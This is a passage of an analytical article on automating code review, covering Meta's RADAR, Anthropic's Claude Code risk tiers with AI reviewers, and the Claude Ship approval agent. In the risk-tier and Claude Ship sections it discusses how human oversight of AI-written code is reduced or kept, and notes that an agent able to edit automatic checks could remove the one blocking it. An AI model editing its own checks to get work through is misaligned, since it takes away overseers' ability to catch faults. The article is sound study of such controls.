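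The paper concludes that Meta widened the threshold "without degrading safety". Given the combined ratio, a disaster is unlikely, but the ratio can't rule out a rise in incidents or show whether Meta could safely go to 60 or 70 percent.

Thresholds for people's changes may also be looser in practice than the default. The default admits only the safest 5 percent, but RADAR's first stage for these changes passed 26.31 percent of them. Some organisations may have raised the limit, or the pass rate may leave out changes that failed an earlier check.

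### Where the reviewers' time goes

Meta argues that RADAR lets people spend more time on risky changes because they don't have to read the safe ones. The speed results don't test this, because they cover the changes RADAR handled and not the ones left for people. The paper reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible, since a 100 percent reduction would bring the time to zero. DX interprets the figure as 3.3 times faster, or about 70 percent less time. Simple changes would probably have closed sooner than others even without RADAR.

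How much time RADAR saves reviewers depends on how long they used to spend on the changes it now handles. If it handles 40 percent of changes but those took up only 10 percent of reading time, reviewers get back 10 percent of their time, which would offset little of a threefold increase in code.

Meta has also used the score to direct more human attention to risky changes, and tested this in a randomised trial. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, covers more than 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5 percent. For some of them, Meta's review tool assigned an extra reviewer and warned the author if they tried to land the change without that person's approval or a similar one. Authors could dismiss the warning by giving a reason.

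The changes with an extra reviewer received more comments and revisions. The share whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56 percent, while reviewing time rose by only 0.45 percent. In a second trial, which used a better method of choosing the reviewer, the chosen reviewer left 9.94 percent more comments. These results are good evidence that Meta can direct reviewers towards risky code, but weaker evidence that it prevented incidents, because the main improvement was in the risk score itself.

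Reviewers also learn about the code by reading it. Adams and colleagues mention an analysis which found that RADAR currently does little to reduce this learning, because the changes it handles differ from those people usually review. They give no figures, and they warn that the finding may not hold as RADAR covers more changes.

### Beyond Meta

PyTorch (2026), a widely used open-source machine learning project, announced in May that it would build its own version of RADAR to remove delays for pull requests that were already easy to review, without lowering the standard for merging. Because RADAR is "predicated on trust of the author", PyTorch limited automatic approval to maintainers who already had the right to approve changes to the files being modified. A pull request from anyone else would still need a human reviewer, even if the code was identical to a maintainer's.

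InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that the system, called GreenLight, was approving maintainers' pull requests by November. It also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the code-analysis company Sonar have described similar methods. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) explains that Anthropic's Claude Code team tries to minimize human review time without increasing reverts or incidents.

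In May, PyTorch still refused unreviewed AI-generated code in its main repository. But it was willing to consider such code if a human had reviewed an accompanying verifier, a program that checks whether the code's output is correct. The reviewer would then approve the verifier and might never read the code.

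## The Claude Code team's review by risk tier

Meta built RADAR to pick out changes that people needn't read. The Claude Code team at Anthropic instead has machines review every change and requires a person's approval only when the risk calls for it. Claude writes about 90 percent of Claude Code's code, so machines often review code that AI wrote.

### Two repositories

Anthropic has published figures for two bodies of code that are easy to confuse. The first is its main repository, a monorepo that many projects share. Anthropic (2026) reports that merges there rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. The company's chart, reproduced in Willison's *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (2026), shows about 1,000 merges on a weekday in January, about 17,000 in early September and a peak of 30,401 on September 9. The 30,000 figure may therefore be closer to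 a record than to an ordinary day.

Even so, nobody could review that many changes in the old way. At ten minutes each, 30,000 changes a day would take 5,000 hours to review, or a full eight-hour day for 625 people.

Claude Code has its own repository, where merges more than doubled between June and September. Claude's share of the merged code there differs from its share across the company, which Anthropic put at about 80 percent in August. The review process and results below cover only the Claude Code team.

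### One change, from request to release

Suppose an engineer asks Claude to make a program retry a request when a server is too busy to handle it. The server's reply can include a Retry-After field, which specifies how long to wait. Claude writes code that reads the field as a number of seconds, but the field can also hold a date. In that case the conversion fails, the wait drops to zero, and the program sends requests as fast as it can, possibly until the server goes down. Anthropic used this bug to demonstrate its review tool, according to a Chinese news article from 凤凰网, *Claude能自己批代码了！8个月前还说那是人的事* (2026).

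Osmani, Lunt and Wang describe the checks such a change would go through. Before there is a pull request, Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter, which flags suspicious or untidy code. The tests pass if they use only numbers as inputs. A second agent then reviews the diff without seeing the conversation in which the first agent wrote the code.

Once the pull request is open, automatic checks run again on several platforms, and any failure blocks the merge. Meanwhile, several AI reviewers look for bugs in parallel. Verifier agents vote on each finding, and findings that pass the vote are posted on the pull request in order of severity. A separate review looks for security problems, and an open finding from either review also blocks the merge. To catch the Retry-After bug, a reviewer has to know that the field can hold a date, which the diff doesn't show.

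A classifier then reads the change and decides how many people must approve it. 凤凰网 describes three tiers.

| Risk tier | What falls in it | People who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, or features not yet open to the public | None |
| Medium | Changes between the two extremes | One |
| High | A small set of the most critical code | Two |

At least one person must review some kinds of code, whatever the classifier decides. 凤凰网 lists billing, authentication (checking who a user is) and the files that control the automatic checks. *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a critique of the process by a developer who blogs as paddo, also lists the auto-updater (paddo, 2026). The team probably requires this because a broken updater might be unable to deliver its own fix, and an agent that can edit the automatic checks could remove the one that is blocking it.

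People also own particular areas. In July, Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team told Willison that a code owner must approve any change to the system prompt, the standing instructions Claude Code gives its model (*A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, 2026).

After approval, the change enters a merge queue, which runs the checks again with the change applied to the latest version of the shared code. This matters when many changes merge at once, because two changes that pass the checks separately can fail when combined. For example, one might rename a function while the other adds a call to the old name.

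The merged change usually starts behind a flag, a switch that turns a feature on or off without new code. Anthropic's employees use it first, then users on the "latest" release channel, and later those on the "stable" channel. The author and the engineer on call watch for problems. If they find any, they can switch off the flag, write a fix or revert the change.

Most of these steps existed before agents did, but more now depends on the last ones. A team that can switch off a bad feature within minutes can tolerate more faults getting through review, provided that the damage is reversible. A charge to the wrong customer or a leaked password cannot be undone, which is probably another reason why a person always reviews billing and authentication changes.

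### At most one person, who may be the author

The team aims to merge most pull requests with at most one human involved, who can be the author, without increasing reverts or incidents.

This goal is more ambitious than it may look, because a pull request that one engineer opens and a colleague approves already involves two people. Most changes can meet the goal only if they need no approval from a second person, either because they fall in the lowest tier or because Claude opened the pull request and the person who asked for it also approves it.

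A person can be "in the loop" without having read the code. An engineer might type a sentence into Slack, the workplace chat program, and let Claude do the rest. By July, Anthropic's internal version of Claude Tag, an agent that takes requests in Slack, was landing 65 percent of the product engineering team's pull requests. If the classifier puts such a change in the lowest tier, it can merge with only that engineer in the loop and without anyone reading the code.

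As paddo notes, an agent's approval never counts toward the human approvals a change requires. A change in the highest tier needs approval from two people, however many agents have passed it.

To see whether it is saving human time, the team tracks the number of human approvals and comments per pull request and how long each pull request waits for a person. For approvals, it looks at the median and the 95th percentile, which only one change in twenty exceeds. A median of zero would mean that at least half of all changes merged without a human approval. The team uses revert and incident rates as a guardrail, reasoning that if they rise, people are spending the saved time on repairs.

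None of these measures is inspection time per line, and Osmani, Lunt and Wang reject the idea behind that metric. They call "did a human read the code?" an imprecise proxy and prefer to ask what could go wrong with a change and which check should catch it. That approach is reasonable only if the team knows what its checks miss.

Cat Wu, who also works on Claude Code, told Willison that the team reduced human review gradually, over more than six months. At first people reviewed everything. When the AI reviewer seemed to be catching every issue in certain files, people stopped reviewing changes to those files. By July, Claude alone reviewed many changes to the outer layers of the product, while code owners still read every change to its core. Wu said the team was trying to remove the need for humans in the loop entirely.

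"Every issue" here can only mean every issue that somebody found. Once people stop reading the changes, the evidence that justified removing human review starts to go out of date, as it does for Meta's runbooks.

### More merges, and a smaller share reverted

Between June and September 2026, the team more than doubled the number of pull requests it merged, while reverts as a share of merges dropped by over 40 percent. The share fell, but the number of reverts may still have risen. With an exact doubling and an exact 40 percent fall,

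2 × 0.6 = 1.2

so there would be 20 percent more reverts than before. For example, if the team reverted 50 of 1,000 changes in one month, it would later revert 60 of 2,000. The number would stay level only if the share fell by half. Since both published figures are minimums, the true number could have gone either way.

The share is the better guide to the quality of individual changes, which improved by that measure. The number matters more to the people who use Claude Code and to the engineers who clean up after a bad release.

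The cause of the drop in the share is harder to determine. Anthropic released several new models over the summer, including Fable 5 on June 9 and Opus 5 on July 24, and better models write better code regardless of who reviews it. Wu's account also suggests that Claude was already reviewing much of the code alone by July, so the figures compare a largely automated process with a later version of that process, rather than human review with machine review.

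Two habits could also lower the share of changes reverted without preventing any faults. When the team handles a bad change by switching off a flag or writing a quick fix, it doesn't count as a revert, so wider use of flags would lower the share. Smaller pull requests would have the same effect. Suppose one change in twenty contains a fault and is reverted. If agents split each change in two and the fault is in only one half, merges double and the share reverted drops from 5 percent to 2.5, although the code is identical. Osmani, Lunt and Wang give no sign that either habit explains the result, but the published figures don't rule them out.

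The figures came out on October 15, so the September changes also had less time to go wrong. This favours the later months, though probably only slightly, because teams tend to revert broken code quickly.

The results are still evidence against the most pessimistic forecast, that machine review would let through much more bad code than human review had. The team had twice as many changes and fewer people reading them, yet its revert rate didn't rise for faults that show up within weeks.

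### What the AI reviewers find in small and large changes

Anthropic gave more detail about its AI reviewers in March 2026, when it first offered them to customers. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company had been running the system on nearly every pull request for months. The last column below follows from the others.

| Size of the pull request | Share with findings | Average number of findings | Findings per 1,000 lines |
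|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 lines | 31% | 0.5 | More than 10 |
| Over 1,000 lines | 84% | 7.5 | Fewer than 7.5 |

The averages must include pull requests with no findings, because the average for small changes is 0.5 and any pull request with findings has at least one. Small changes with findings therefore averaged about 1.6 findings (0.5 / 0.31), and large ones about 9 (7.5 / 0.84).

Larger changes produce more findings, but fewer per line. If the small changes averaged 20 lines and the large ones 2,000, Anthropic's system found 15 times as many issues in 100 times as many lines. The Cisco study found a similar fall in human reviewers' defects per line. Fatigue or haste could explain the fall for people but not for Anthropic's system, which assigns more agents to large or complex changes. Large changes may contain more repetitive or automatically generated code, with less in it to find,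 or the agents may also miss more when there is more to read. Testing these explanations would require planting known faults in the code, as it would with human reviewers.

The figure for small changes may be the more useful one, because people tend to approve these changes with little scrutiny. Nearly a third of changes under 50 lines had something worth raising. In one case, a single changed line in a live service looked routine but would have broken authentication. The engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it. A team that sorted changes by length alone would have put that line in the safest group, which is a good argument for a classifier that looks at what a change does.

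The AI reviewers also read code well outside the diff. On TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, they found a bug in code next to the change, where a mismatch was silently wiping stored encryption keys. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) notes that one reviewer of the Claude Code team's own code spent most of its effort on existing code.

The parcel change needed that kind of review, since its fault was in a file outside the diff. An AI reviewer that searched the whole project for callers of `parcel_weight` would probably have found it. For faults like this one, machine review is a different check from reading the diff, and quite possibly a better one. It wouldn't reveal why the shop wanted kilograms, though, because nobody wrote the reason down.

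The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16 percent before it used the system to 54 percent afterwards. Engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of the findings as incorrect, which is impressive if they checked every finding, but they may have ignored doubtful ones without marking them. These figures also don't measure whether fewer bugs reached the product.

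Machine review has drawbacks. In March the average review took about 20 minutes and cost customers $15 to $25. AI reviewers can also keep raising objections. One pull request that Claude both wrote and reviewed went through more than 50 rounds overnight before its author stopped it, and the reviewer now stops after three rounds and prompts the author to rethink. The engineers who rebuilt Anthropic's version control system, quoted by Willison, found review by hostile agents very effective but sometimes "myopic", and had to steer Claude away from complicated defences against hypothetical problems.

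### Every reviewer is Claude

The bug hunters, verifiers and security reviewers are all instances of Claude, which also writes most of the code. paddo argues that this undermines the votes, because five instances of Claude would share any blind spot Claude has.

A small calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose one reviewer misses a certain kind of bug one time in five. If five reviewers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all of them miss it is

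0.2^5 = 0.00032

or about 1 in 3,000. If they all make the same mistakes, the chance is still one in five, and the extra four have added nothing. Real reviewers fall somewhere in between. The verifiers don't help here, since they vote only on bugs that another agent has already reported. They can remove a false alarm but can't recover a bug that every hunter overlooked.

In his own projects, paddo has models from other companies review changes that Claude has already reviewed. His records from September 20 to October 27 contain 51 of these second reviews. In 45 of them, the second model found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment timed out, and another let a user read someone else's files.

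He says the numbers are rough. His Claude reviews ran at medium effort, and some of the bugs were in code added between the two reviews. The 44 serious bugs came from about ten changes, and one pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews that found a serious bug, so the evidence is closer to ten cases than to 51. About a quarter of the other models' findings were wrong.

To settle the matter, the log would also need a second review by Claude, which might have found many of the same bugs simply because it was a second review. paddo has some evidence against this from his tests of how models write code. Opus, one of the Claude models, failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. But those runs tested writing code rather than reviewing it, and on another change every company's model failed.

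The Claude Code team partly addresses the problem of shared blind spots with review layers that aren't language models. Tests and type checks don't share Claude's blind spots, except where Claude wrote them, and neither do the employees who use each new version first. After an incident, the team also adds the pull request that caused it to a collection of past failures and makes sure that later versions of the reviewer catch it. This should steadily close the blind spots that have caused incidents, but it can't do much about those that haven't caused one yet.

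The objection seems right in principle, but nobody has measured how much it matters for a process as thorough as this one. It wouldn't be hard for Anthropic to find out by having another company's model review a few hundred randomly chosen merged changes and counting the serious bugs that all the Claude reviewers had missed.

### Damage that no revert records

Some kinds of harm would not affect the revert rate for a long time, so four months of revert figures are weak evidence about them. Brian Houck of DX uses the researcher Margaret-Anne Storey's terms "cognitive debt" and "intent debt" for a growing gap between what a system does and what the people responsible for it understand about why. According to Houck, this gap causes problems months later, in an outage, a handover or a redesign, when nobody remembers the reasoning behind the code.

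The Claude Code team accepts part of the premise. According to InfoQ, it says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. That is arguably true of any large project, and Shihipar said much the same to Willison about codebases in general, but somebody used to know each part because they had written it. Now that Claude writes nine-tenths of the code and the lowest tier needs no approval, there could be parts of Claude Code that no person has ever read.

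The team's rule is "You land it, you own it", meaning that whoever merges a change is responsible for it afterwards. Having an owner for each change helps when something breaks, but an owner who has never read the code is no better prepared to fix it than anyone else. Claude can explain the code to them, which may be enough, though it will take a few years of outages to find out.

It is also uncertain how far other teams can copy the process. Osmani, writing as addyo, pointed out in *Agentic Code Review* that a solo developer with no users faces a different problem from a team maintaining a ten-year-old application. Claude Code has advantages that a hospital's records system lacks: it came out in February 2025, its makers use it all day, and they can release fixes quickly.

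### Houck and Laycock on what review is for

Osmani, Lunt and Wang say code review serves to find problems before release and to build a shared understanding of the code across the team. Their process mostly concerns finding problems, but Houck thinks it is the shared understanding that is in danger. He cites a Microsoft study in which most developers named finding defects as a main reason for review, yet only 14 percent of review comments were about defects. More than half of the developers said they also used review to explore other solutions.

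Houck would let AI handle the routine work and flag risky changes, so that people don't have to read everything. He admires the care Meta took with RADAR, but he worries about the combined effect of small, sensible decisions. A team might classify one change as low-risk, automate the review of another and skip an approval on a third, and by the end of the year its junior engineers might have stopped learning how the senior ones think.

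Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, had debated Houck on a panel and answered him in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (Laycock, 2026). She agrees that the understanding matters and that teams risk losing it, but she disputes that review is a good way to get it. She asks why a team would wait until the code is finished to discuss whether it built the right thing.

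She writes that "we need engineers to understand systems, not diffs", and she would move each of review's jobs earlier. A team can compare solutions before building one. Junior engineers learn more by working beside an experienced colleague than by reading that colleague's finished code. Architects can turn important constraints into "fitness functions", automatic tests of a system's overall design. People would then review only exceptions, such as changes that alter the architecture, cross a sensitive security boundary or make the team uneasy.

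The Microsoft figure supports both Houck and Laycock. If only one review comment in seven concerns a defect, a machine that finds defects replaces only a small part of what reviewers do, as Houck says. But the figure also suggests that a compulsory inspection of finished code is an odd place to do the rest of that work, as Laycock argues.

They mainly disagree about what teams will do with the time saved. Laycock's proposal works if engineers who stop reviewing start designing and programming together. Pairing takes two people for as long as the work lasts, and a company that has just removed a bottleneck will be tempted to use the saved time to produce more instead. Review at least happens by default, because a change can't merge without it. Neither offers a trial in which some teams replaced review with earlier collaboration and others didn't, so for now the choice depends on how much one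 trusts a team to keep collaborating early when nothing requires it.

The Claude Code team's risk tiers look a lot like Laycock's review by exception, though she might not welcome the comparison because she objects to having an AI agent imitate the human reviewer so that a company can keep the same process at higher speed. Some of the team's other habits are closer to what she has in mind. Engineers often make requests to Claude in shared Slack channels, where designers and colleagues can join in during the work, and Shihipar said that this is good for teaching people. They learn how to direct Claude and what the product should do, but they may learn less about the code.

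### Claude Ship

In March, Anthropic told customers that its AI reviewer wouldn't approve pull requests, because that was "still a human call". On November 23, the company launched Claude Ship, which includes an agent that can approve them.

*A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes the product's three agents. Code Review looks for bugs. PR Steward, still in beta, repairs failed tests, resolves conflicts and responds to comments. Claude Approvals, also in beta, decides whether a change still needs human review and can approve it if it doesn't. According to *Claude Ship* (Cornelißen, 2026), GitHub had already let Copilot approve changes in September.

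The customer's team writes the rules for Claude Approvals in a policy file. GitHub's older CODEOWNERS file, which assigns reviewers, goes only by a change's location, so fixing a typo in a critical folder still needs the owner's approval. Claude Approvals also considers what the change does. In one example, it approves documentation changes by itself but sends billing changes to a person.

One Reddit user quoted by 凤凰网 complained that teams had brought in human reviewers because they didn't trust Claude to check its own work, and that the solution was now to have Claude check it. Anthropic's design does separate the roles. PR Steward can repair a failing test, but it can't approve or merge any change, including its own. Claude Approvals reads the policy only from the main branch, so neither a developer nor an agent can loosen the rules in the same change that would benefit from it. But all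 three agents are Claude, and separating their duties doesn't fix any blind spot they share.

People now make the approval decision when they write the policy file. As with a runbook at Meta, a single line in it can approve a whole class of later changes, so it deserves a slower reading than almost any one pull request. Anthropic recommends that teams first run the approver in a mode that only records what it would have done, and begin with changes such as spelling corrections. People still review the same changes during that trial, so the team can count how often Claude would have approved something that a colleague sent back.
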